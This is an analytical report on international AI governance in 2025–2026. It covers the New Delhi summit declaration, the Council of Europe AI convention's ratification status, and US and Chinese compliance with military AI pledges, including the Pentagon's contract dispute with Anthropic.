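The New Delhi declaration appeared on 21 February 2026, after the summit. Daily Sabah reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, and News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the same total of 88 that evening. Telangana Today later reported 91 countries and organisations. The copy on the Belgrade embassy's site (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 89 endorsers, made up of 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, so it probably dates from between the two counts.

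The wording was close to final well before the summit. A revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), is almost identical to the published version. If the United States obtained concessions, it did so before then. The draft does not show who proposed what, and India, which co-hosted the Paris summit, may have chosen cautious language from the start after seeing the United States and Britain refuse the text there.

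The two texts overlap in subject matter but differ in most of the passages that matter here.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a priority; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as a foundation for trust and economic benefits; no mention of safety |
| Governance | Closer coordination of international governance; renewed commitment to the UN dialogue and scientific panel | "Shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty"; no mention of governance |
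| Sustainability | A priority, and part of the title | Importance of developing energy-efficient AI systems |
| Inclusion | Part of the title; references to human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | Affordable access to AI, training for workers, and benefits "shared by humanity" |
| Voluntary measures | A brief reference to the voluntary commitments from earlier summits | Nearly every initiative described as voluntary |

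The New Delhi declaration never uses the words "safety", "governance", "sustainable" or "inclusive", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. It still addresses some of the underlying concerns in milder form. A government worried about AI's electricity use could cite the passage on energy efficiency, and one worried about poorer countries could cite those on access. The biggest losses were on governance, where the declaration no longer mentions the UN dialogue and panel, and on safety, where it has no equivalent of the Paris reference to Bletchley and Seoul.

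The endorsers recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures" in place of safety. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can use. This could help a country without its own safety institute. But no endorser promised to contribute to it, and the declaration contains nothing on whether developers should test their models before release.

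### Did the United States return because the text required less?

The omissions from the New Delhi declaration closely match the reported American objections to the Paris one. Politico reported that the United States objected to the words "sustainable" and "inclusive" in Paris, and neither appears in the New Delhi text. CSIS also mentions multilateralism, which the New Delhi text reduces to a general call for international cooperation.

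A speech at the New Delhi summit is more direct evidence that the administration was still hostile to the main things India had left out of the declaration. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered on 20 February, the day before the declaration appeared, he attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". He also criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name for maintaining a "general atmosphere of fear". The Global Dialogue was one of the two bodies that participants in Paris had committed to starting.

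The US position on governance had hardened. Vance had wanted international regimes of the right kind, whereas Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said this while delegates were still awaiting the leaders' statement, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report. The United States still moved from refusing a declaration to endorsing one, which suggests that the change was mostly in the text.

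Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) offers a similar but more hopeful reading. It points to the declaration's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks and suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation on those terms while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. MeriTalk likewise saw the American signature as part of a global shift toward voluntary safety measures and faster innovation.

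Voluntariness alone can't explain the change, though, because the Paris statement was non-binding too. Endorsing it would have required almost nothing of the United States beyond support for a UN dialogue that governments had already agreed to hold, so the New Delhi text barely reduced the practical burden. By refusing to sign in Paris, the United States avoided endorsing ideas it was publicly attacking. Its signature in New Delhi is therefore little evidence of whether it would accept a commitment that placed a real burden on it.

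Another reading is that the United States signed in New Delhi because the summits had moved toward its own priorities. Brookings describes a shift in focus from safety at Bletchley and Seoul to "action" in Paris, and then to adoption and development in New Delhi. Kratsios called the same shift "clearly a positive development". He described adoption as the "critical bottleneck" for AI, and the New Delhi declaration says "wide-scale adoption" has "unprecedented potential" for economic and social development.

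The United States also had a commercial interest in the summit. In his speech, Kratsios promoted the American AI Exports Program, which helps other countries buy American chips, cloud services and models. He announced support for including foreign companies in these packages, new programmes to finance purchases in developing countries, and a Tech Corps of volunteers to help with deployment. Senior State and Commerce Department officials accompanied him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A declaration on making AI affordable and widely available helps promote these exports, and rejecting the host's text would have been awkward for a delegation looking for customers.

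The two readings are hard to separate because India removed the governance language and put more weight on adoption in the same document. The removals probably mattered more, since the Paris statement already included innovation and AI deployment among its priorities and the United States still refused to sign it. Kratsios also doubted that the change in how governments described the summits was much more than "cosmetic". If he was right, the new emphasis would have been a poor reason to sign.

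The next summit, which Switzerland hosts in Geneva in 2027, may test the two readings. If its text keeps the emphasis on adoption but restores a commitment to international governance, an American refusal would support the first reading, and an endorsement would support the second.

### Britain's change of position

Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain by the reasons it gave for refusing in Paris. It had refused the Paris statement for lacking clarity on global governance, then endorsed a New Delhi declaration that contains nothing on global governance. On security, the New Delhi text notes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", which hardly addresses the "harder questions" about national security that Britain had raised a year earlier.

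The Law Gazette wrote in 2025 that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain seemed to want more from the text and the United States less. The New Delhi declaration was closer to what the United States wanted, and both countries signed it. This makes it more likely that the American position influenced Britain in at least one of the two decisions.

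Britain could reply that the declarations had different aims. A vague text that claims to coordinate governance might do some harm, for example by letting governments treat the issue as settled, while a text about access and skills makes no such claim. This defence is reasonable, but the government didn't make it in its statements about Paris.

Other countries' decisions may also have influenced Britain. In Paris, the United States, a powerful ally, also refused to sign. In New Delhi, Britain would have been refusing a text that the United States, China and the rest of the G7 had all accepted, even though endorsing it had no downside. But Britain endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI that same month without the United States. The evidence is therefore consistent with a government that gives weight to Washington's position but doesn't always follow it.

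### What did China's signatures cost?

China endorsed both declarations, and neither seems to have required it to change anything. The Paris statement's position on access was one China already held. Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes China as promoting open-source AI on the grounds that accessibility would spread the benefits worldwide. The warning against market concentration was probably more uncomfortable for the United States, since Kratsios later boasted that the biggest American AI and chip companies were each worth more than the entire FTSE 100.

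The human-rights language in the Paris text was the part most likely to cause China difficulty, because critics could quote it against the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance and censorship. But the statement did not define a rights-based AI system or set up a complaints procedure, so China risked at most some embarrassment by signing. Signing also let China appear as the cooperative power at a summit where the United States had refused. The New Delhi declaration dropped even the human-rights language, and its endorsers agreed to respect national sovereignty.

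China's signatures, like most of its record so far, are therefore consistent with choosing to sign texts that suit it, though it could also sincerely support those texts.

The same is largely true of the other endorsers in New Delhi. They include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel, and governments that disagree about so much were unlikely to agree on anything demanding. The endorsers also disagreed about what they were endorsing. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as reaffirming a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", while on the same day Kratsios rejected global governance altogether. The EU and the United States could both endorse the declaration because it took no position on whether AI should be governed globally.

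An endorsement of this kind mainly shows that a government had no objection serious enough to keep it from signing. The American endorsement is somewhat informative, because Washington had shown in Paris that it was willing to refuse. To show commitment, a government would have to do something the declaration left optional, such as contributing its own testing tools to the Trusted AI Commons or paying for computing power that poorer countries lack.

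## What has become of the American and British signatures on the Council of Europe's AI convention?

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, unlike the summit declarations. The United States and Britain both signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. By late October 2026 neither had ratified it or withdrawn its signature.

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including Britain but not the United States, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its AI convention accordingly deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no special rules for frontier models and does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, two of the main worries at the early summits. But the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political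 texts that inspired the negotiators.

### What the convention requires

The convention aims to make everything done with an AI system, from design to retirement, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". These are the main duties in the convention's text:

| Subject | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| Principles (Articles 7 to 12) | Take measures on human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability |
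| Remedies (Article 14) | Make sure that people whose rights an AI system may significantly affect can get enough information to contest a decision, and can complain to an authority |
| Safeguards (Article 15) | Provide procedural protections for those people, and seek to ensure that users know when they are dealing with an AI system |
| Risk assessment (Article 16) | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, document them, and require testing before first use "where appropriate" |
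| Reporting (Article 24) | Report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Set up or designate an independent mechanism with the powers and resources to check compliance |

Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. It names no such uses, and a party could make the assessment and ban nothing.

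These are legal duties, but they leave each party a lot of choice. Measures are to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and likelihood of harm, which each party judges for itself. The explanatory report adds that existing laws can be enough, that non-binding guidance can count as a measure, and that the convention is not meant to create new human-rights obligations. A country that already protects these rights well might need little new legislation.

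The duties on oversight and remedies are the easiest to check, because an outsider can find out whether an independent body exists and whether people can complain to it. Enforcement is weak because the convention sets no penalties, parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and a party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

### How far it covers private companies

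Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a benefits system under a government contract. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, such as a company selling a chatbot to the public. For this activity, a party must still "address risks and impacts", but it can choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Those measures may be administrative or voluntary, according to the explanatory report.

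Each party has to declare how it will cover private actors when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database shows three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States and Britain made no declaration when they signed, so they would have to make one if they ratified.

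This flexibility is largely the result of American pressure. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study, reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let parties opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including by contractors, and wanted the convention to cover other companies only where a party opted in. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies by executive order, but Congress had not decided how to regulate companies, and American negotiators did not want to pre-empt its decision.

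Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach won and that most private activity is exempt, which slightly overstates the American victory. Every party must address private-sector risks and explain its approach publicly, which a true exemption would not require. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, even finds the two options in Article 3(1)(b) difficult to tell apart. Still, a government that relied entirely on voluntary measures could plausibly claim to comply, which is far from what the Commission wanted.

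The published drafts fit this account. According to Stoyanova, the early drafts applied to both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, including a right to human review. The July 2023 draft dropped both features. The drafts don't show which governments asked for the changes, because the negotiating positions remain confidential, so the evidence of what Washington wanted comes mostly from interviews and leaks. According to one leak, reported by the news site Euractiv and relayed in Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, the United States had proposed keeping civil-society groups out of the drafting.

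In January 2024 SIIA, an American software trade association, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken urging him to oppose binding standards for private companies. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) warned that giving regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" would jeopardise American leadership in AI. Direct regulation of companies had dropped out of the draft six months earlier, so the letter can't explain why the United States first took its position, but it may have made that position harder to soften in the last two months of talks.

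The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. This gap is especially large for the United States, whose most capable models come from private companies.

### National security, defence and research

The convention does not apply to national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The Council of Europe reads the national security exemption fairly narrowly. Under its reading, the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian use of systems built for both security and civilian purposes. A government that invokes national security will usually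 be the first to judge whether the exemption applies, and the secrecy of the work makes that judgment difficult to challenge.

Hoxtell found that American officials wanted the convention to cover national security uses, because they thought states that respect human rights should not make exceptions on those grounds. They also expected such a rule to keep out countries like China, which could not join without accepting it. But EU governments had insisted on leaving national security out of the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States eventually gave way and accepted the national security exemption.

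If this account is right, the leading AI state asked for a stricter rule than its allies would accept. But its motive was partly competitive, and negotiators have reasons to describe their own side's aims generously.

A third exemption covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company can therefore train and test a frontier model largely outside the convention. The explanatory report says that once the model is on the market, it should in principle comply with the convention, including in how the company designed and developed it.

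### The convention is not yet in force

The copy of the Dutch Treaty Database from 23 October 2026 lists 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's of 15 May 2026, which the Council of Europe (2026) also announced. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

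Fifteen Council of Europe member states have signed, including Britain. The EU signed for all 27 of its members, so none of them is listed separately. The three ratifications required from member states must therefore come from these 15, unless other Council members sign first. The remaining one could come from any signatory, including the United States. Neither the United States nor Britain can stop the convention from taking effect, since 14 other member states could ratify it.

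The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification on 15 December 2026, for example, would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

The convention is not yet in force, although some web pages say it is. The latest change logged in the Dutch Treaty Database is Albania's signature of 15 June 2026. Changes have taken between four days and a month to appear there, so the October copy could be missing a very recent one. Even if enough states had ratified in late September, the convention would not enter into force until January 2027.

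### Why China is not a signatory

China could not have signed, because only Council of Europe members, the EU, and non-member states that took part in the negotiations may do so. The explanatory report lists 11 non-European participants, including the United States, Japan and Israel, but not China. The Council of Europe had opened the talks to interested states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. It is unclear whether China ever asked to take part.

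China's absence therefore isn't a refusal. Six of the 11 participants, including Australia and Mexico, are also missing from the October list of signatories. They could have signed, so their absence is stronger evidence of their intentions than China's is.

China could join only by invitation. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may invite a state that did not negotiate it, but only if every existing party consents. If the United States ratified, it would gain a veto over China's entry. According to Hoxtell, American officials saw the convention partly as a tool in the competition with China. The veto could therefore be an argument for ratifying, though only for an administration that already wanted to be a party.

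### What a signature obliges a state to do

Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from "acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of that treaty. The duty lasts until the state ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Britain is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

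Article 18 does not specify how a state should make its intention clear. States usually write to the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, and the United States has done so in two well-known cases.

The first concerned the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002, under President George W. Bush, Under Secretary of State John Bolton wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature.

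The second was the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for international sales of conventional weapons. The Obama administration signed it in September 2013, and the first Trump administration sent a letter in nearly identical words in July 2019.

"Unsigning", as this is often called, ends the duty under Article 18 but leaves the signature on record. The UN's lists still show both American signatures, with a note about the letters. American officials also seem to have thought a signature had some legal effect, since otherwise they would have had little reason to send letters disclaiming it.

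A similar letter about the AI convention would go to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, who must notify the other signatories of any communication about the treaty. The United States could send one at any time without giving reasons or asking Congress, and the news would probably become public quickly.

### What would defeat the convention's purpose?

Article 18 is easiest to apply when a treaty concerns a particular object. If a state signs a treaty promising to return a ship and then sinks the ship, the treaty can no longer serve its purpose. A human-rights convention doesn't concern an object that a state could destroy, so lawyers would have to argue about how serious an act must be to breach Article 18.

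Two hypothetical cases come close to a clear breach of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. In one, a signatory's government builds an AI system to find and silence its critics before an election. In the other, a signatory passes a law that bars every court and regulator from hearing complaints about AI decisions by public authorities. The AI convention exists to prevent the first, and the second would remove the remedies it requires. A defender could still reply that a later government might reverse the law before ratifying. Both acts would probably also violate the state's existing human-rights obligations, so Article 18 would add little.

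Ordinary changes of policy fall well short of breaching Article 18. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he removed part of the policy that American negotiators had relied on when they accepted rules for the public sector. But the convention lets each party choose its own measures, and a state that has only signed does not yet need any. If Article 18 required a signatory to carry out the whole treaty before ratifying it, ratification would be pointless.

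Leaving the convention unratified does not defeat its purpose either. The text makes ratification a separate decision with no deadline, and a state that waits does not stop others from ratifying or from following the convention's principles at home. So neither the United States nor Britain has broken a promise by waiting. But their compliance with Article 18 reveals little, because it has required almost nothing of them.

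### Washington since the signing

The October list shows no American ratification or renunciation. Ratification was unlikely even before Trump returned to office, because it would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, the Global Governance Institute found it hard to imagine senators approving any major new human-rights treaty. Negotiators had weakened the rules on companies partly to attract the United States, and may have gained only a signature in return.

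The second Trump administration's public position makes ratification even less likely. When Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, he did not mention this convention, and his statement is too general to count as clear notice under Article 18. The convention also works mainly through national law, so an official could oppose new global bodies and still accept it. But the administration objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in a non-binding text, so it is unlikely to ratify a treaty with an article on overcoming inequalities.

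Trump's second administration has not sent a letter disavowing the US signature, perhaps because it sees some value in keeping the option to join open, or because the signature requires so little that it has not given the convention much attention. Such letters can also come late. Bush's administration sent its letter after almost 16 months in office, and Trump's first administration took about 30. His second had been in office for 21 months on 23 October 2026, so the absence of a letter is weak evidence that it wants to keep the signature.

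### London since the signing

Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed the convention for Britain in Vilnius. The government presented the signature as a beginning, and the Law Gazette described it at the time as the government's first step toward regulating AI. Ministers have since cited the signature without saying when Britain will ratify the convention.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has asked about the convention at least twice. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he asked on 3 February 2026 when Britain would ratify the convention and how it would implement it. Lord Leong, answering for the government, spoke of working with the Council of Europe and other organisations but did not address either question. In March, a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026) gave the signature as an example of Britain helping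 to shape international AI initiatives.

Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June, quoting the government's own statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, gave no date for ratification in her reply, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She stressed that the convention is flexible, creates no new human-rights obligations, and allows a country to regulate sector by sector, as Britain mostly does.

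Her description of the convention is accurate, but it makes the delay more puzzling, because if ratifying would require so little, Britain could do it easily. Perhaps officials want to settle domestic AI legislation before they declare how they will treat private companies. They may also be reluctant to accept obligations that the United States is unlikely to share, or the convention may be a low priority. Nothing in the ministers' answers supports one of these explanations over the others.

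Britain's delay in ratifying isn't unusual so far. The EU took 20 months to ratify, even though it already had the AI Act. None of the other 14 Council of Europe member states that signed has ratified, including Norway, which promised on the day the convention opened for signature to apply its obligations to companies. If several of them ratify and Britain still has no date for doing so, it will be more reasonable to say that Britain has let its signature lapse.

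## Have the United States and China acted on their pledges about military AI?

The Council of Europe's convention does not apply to national defence, so the main promises about military AI are in four other texts, none of them legally binding. One is a declaration that the US State Department drafted, and the others are the outcome documents of the three REAIM summits. The United States endorsed the declaration and the first two REAIM texts, while China endorsed only the text from the first summit, in The Hague. Britain endorsed all four and co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul.

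### What the American declaration asks for

The State Department released the first version of its declaration in February 2023, at the Hague summit. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this version as essentially a restatement of existing American policy and notes that no other country publicly joined it. One obstacle was a passage on AI in nuclear command and control. Some governments thought it would legitimise nuclear weapons, according to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

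The United States dropped the nuclear passage and relaunched the declaration in November 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, counted 47 endorsers later that month. The cut weakened the text, but the United States seems to have made it to win support rather than to avoid the commitment. In September 2024, it endorsed the REAIM text from Seoul, which included a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 2024).

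The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures. States should:

1. make sure their armed forces adopt and implement these principles
2. take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law, and consider how AI could help protect civilians
3. have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons
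4. act to minimise unintended bias
5. make sure that the people involved take appropriate care
6. develop systems with methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can audit
7. train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits, and to avoid trusting it too readily
8. give each system explicit, well-defined uses
9. test systems rigorously throughout their life, and check that those which keep learning have not lost critical safety features
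10. build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The endorsers only "believe" that states "should" do these things, but they commit more firmly at the end of the declaration, where they say they "will" implement the measures, release appropriate information about how they do so, and continue discussions with one another. A government that endorsed the text therefore can't easily dismiss all of it as aspiration.

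The declaration describes autonomy as a system "operating without further human intervention after activation" and asks states to manage the risks. It does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. This fits what CNAS calls a long-standing American preference for "responsible use" over bans.

The declaration grew out of American policy, so the United States had little to change when it endorsed it. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said the department had championed ethical AI principles and policies on autonomous weapons "for over a decade" and that the declaration built on those efforts. American compliance in 2023 and 2024 is therefore a clear example of selection, in which a state endorses commitments it already largely meets. The period since January 2025 is a better test of whether the pledges affect behavior, because the current administration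 did not write them.

### Did the meetings continue?

The State Department hosted the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note from the American law firm Akin. The declaration had 54 endorsers by then, so at least six of the countries attending had not joined it.

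The endorsers planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. Palayer and Bruun describe their subjects:

- Assurance: testing, safeguards against errors, and the ability of humans to override a system.
- Accountability: training for military personnel, and clear documentation that they can audit.
- Oversight: legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and reducing bias.

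These groups could have made broad measures more precise, for example by agreeing on what counts as rigorous testing. Palayer and Bruun report that the groups' task included technical standards.

By the end of December 2024, the declaration had 58 endorsers. Seven states had joined between November 2023 and March 2024, but only four joined in the next nine months, so growth had slowed before Trump returned to office.

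The last dated activity under the declaration is an event on the margins of a UN meeting on 29 October 2024. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes a programme of expert exchanges and training that was still active. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the next edition of the SIPRI yearbook, reviews the military AI diplomacy of 2025 at length but reports no meeting under the declaration. It mentions the declaration only as one of the initiatives that the UN secretary-general had listed.

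In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits could take on some of it. As a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, Michael Horowitz was well placed to know whether the work had continued.

The United States has probably let the process lapse. It promised to "pursue continued discussions", but at least a year seems to have passed without a public meeting. However, the declaration sets no timetable, officials may still exchange technical advice in private, and a meeting later in 2026 is possible. The other endorsers share some responsibility, since any of the four other working-group chairs could have called a meeting. But the United States created and led the process, and Portugal or Bahrain would have found it difficult to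 run an American initiative that the American government had lost interest in.

### Do American forces follow the measures?

The Pentagon's stated priorities have changed since 2023. Its January 2026 strategy takes an "AI-first" approach. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes Pentagon plans to use AI for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon also wants to use AI agents for office work and to "unleash experimentation".

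None of this breaches the declaration, which does not limit how much AI a state uses or how quickly the state adopts it. The Pentagon would breach it only by skipping the safeguards it promised. Five of the declaration's measures are specific enough to compare with what the United States does.

**Legal review.** States should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so a review is optional. The working group on oversight had mandatory reviews on its agenda and might have made them a requirement. If the group no longer meets, each government can still decide whether lawyers need to examine a new system. An outsider checking compliance would want to know which systems the lawyers reviewed and whether they could block any of them.

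The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" AI applications, but each state decides which applications qualify. In June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which places responsibility for AI within the military and intelligence chains of command, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. This matches the declaration's principle that armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". But command responsibility mostly concerns deployment. A commander can be made to answer for an attack even if no senior official examined the system before soldiers received it.

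**Testing.** Grantland and colleagues point to Biden's 2023 executive order, which told federal agencies to test AI models rigorously. Trump revoked that order, but the declaration does not tie a state to any particular set of rules. The 2026 strategy encourages experimentation, which doesn't conflict with testing either, because trying a system out can reveal its faults. But a force in a hurry may treat a successful trial as a substitute for a thorough test. A strategy document is poor evidence of whether this is happening, because that depends on how many systems reach units, how many testers examine them and whether those testers can delay a system.

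The declaration's training commitment covers both the people who use a system and those who approve its use. As the Pentagon uses AI more widely, the commitment covers more people. Training matters especially for decision support, where a person formally makes the choice but may contribute very little judgement, accepting the machine's recommendation out of habit or lack of time.

The declaration gives "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" as an example of a safeguard. This is straightforward for a drone but more complicated for an AI model that a private company supplies and keeps updating, because both the military and the company may be able to switch it off. In an analysis cited by Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, interprets a clause on vendors in Trump's memorandum as an attempt to give companies less freedom to interrupt, degrade or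 modify their models during national security missions.

That clause is compatible with the declaration, which is about the state's ability to deactivate a system. It also has an obvious justification, since soldiers could be in danger if a supplier cut off a model during an operation. However, the supplier may be the first to discover a fault, and needing government approval to change the model could delay a necessary correction.

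American policy is still compatible with these five measures as written, but the wording leaves so much to each government that only a gross failure, such as fielding a weapon with no testing at all, would clearly contradict it. The promise to release information about implementation was supposed to help, but each state also decides what information is "appropriate" to release. The working groups were the natural place for endorsers to ask each other for more.

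### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, a disagreement in contract negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, made some of these questions public. Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this as an attempt to limit the department's use of the model in military operations.

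Grantland and colleagues also report that American forces used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader. Anthropic's terms of use forbid violent or destructive uses, and the episode contributed to the Pentagon's decision to review its partnership with the company. Nobody has confirmed how the forces used Claude. Using it to help select targets would raise far more concerns than using it to summarise documents beforehand, so its use alone is weak evidence about compliance with the declaration.

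In Trump's memorandum, the administration argues that the government, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. This position has a reasonable basis, since commanders answer to elected officials and are subject to the law of war, while a company's managers answer to its owners. The declaration also places its responsibilities on states. Its ten measures don't cover a supplier's contract terms, so the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's conditions without violating the declaration.

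Critics can reply that limits set by a supplier are most useful when outsiders can't check the government's own limits. If the Pentagon published more about how it reviews and tests autonomous weapons, a company would have less reason to demand a separate guarantee. Anthropic may also know better than its customer which tasks its model performs unreliably.

It is also unclear how the eighth measure, which asks for "explicit, well-defined uses", applies to a general-purpose model such as Claude. Engineers can design and test a missile-defence system for its narrow purpose, but a general-purpose model can do tasks as different as writing reports and helping to plan strikes. The Pentagon could still comply by defining and testing each use separately. A contract that let it use a model for anything lawful would not in itself breach the measure, but it would leave defining those uses entirely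 to the Pentagon.

Congress may provide firmer rules. By July 2026, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This is an early step, but a statute, unlike the declaration, would bind the Pentagon.

### Why did China refuse the Seoul text?

The 2023 Hague text was general enough that both the United States and China endorsed it. Horowitz and Kahn say the REAIM documents typically contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

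The Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action of September 2024, went further. Palayer and Bruun count 20 actions in it, including principles on human responsibility and on being able to understand and trace an AI system's outputs. The text also extends beyond weapons to AI that supports combat decisions, cyber operations and information operations. Sixty-three countries adopted it, including the United States. China, India and Israel took part in the summit but declined to adopt the text, and Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

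GZERO Media's headline links China's refusal to the promise on nuclear weapons. This is plausible, since India also has nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to. But two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the nuclear promise was the obstacle in Seoul, China probably objected to making it at a summit that American allies had organised, not to the principle.

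The third summit partly tests this explanation. The A Coruña text of February 2026 dropped the nuclear promise, which RSIS attributes to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on their arsenals. Nuclear-armed France, Britain and Pakistan endorsed the new text. China did not, and neither India nor Israel appears on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' later list of 45 endorsers. Removing the promise did not bring back any of these three, so they probably had other objections as well.

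### Why did both powers refuse the A Coruña text?

The A Coruña text, Pathways to Action, is the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supports. Organisers postponed the summit by five months from September 2025, and RSIS suggests that governments lost some momentum in that time. Horowitz and Kahn report that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul.

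The text was also less ambitious than some experts had wanted. The Hague summit had set up an independent commission on military AI, whose final report made five core recommendations. According to RSIS, the later summit took up only two of them, on following international law and ethical principles and on guaranteeing human responsibility. It left out the recommendations for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

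The contents probably don't explain the United States' refusal. Waldersee lists clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training among the main points, and the American declaration already includes most of these. Even the request to share information on national oversight resembles the declaration's promise to release information on implementation. Either the administration no longer agreed with commitments the United States had written, or it objected to repeating them in this forum.

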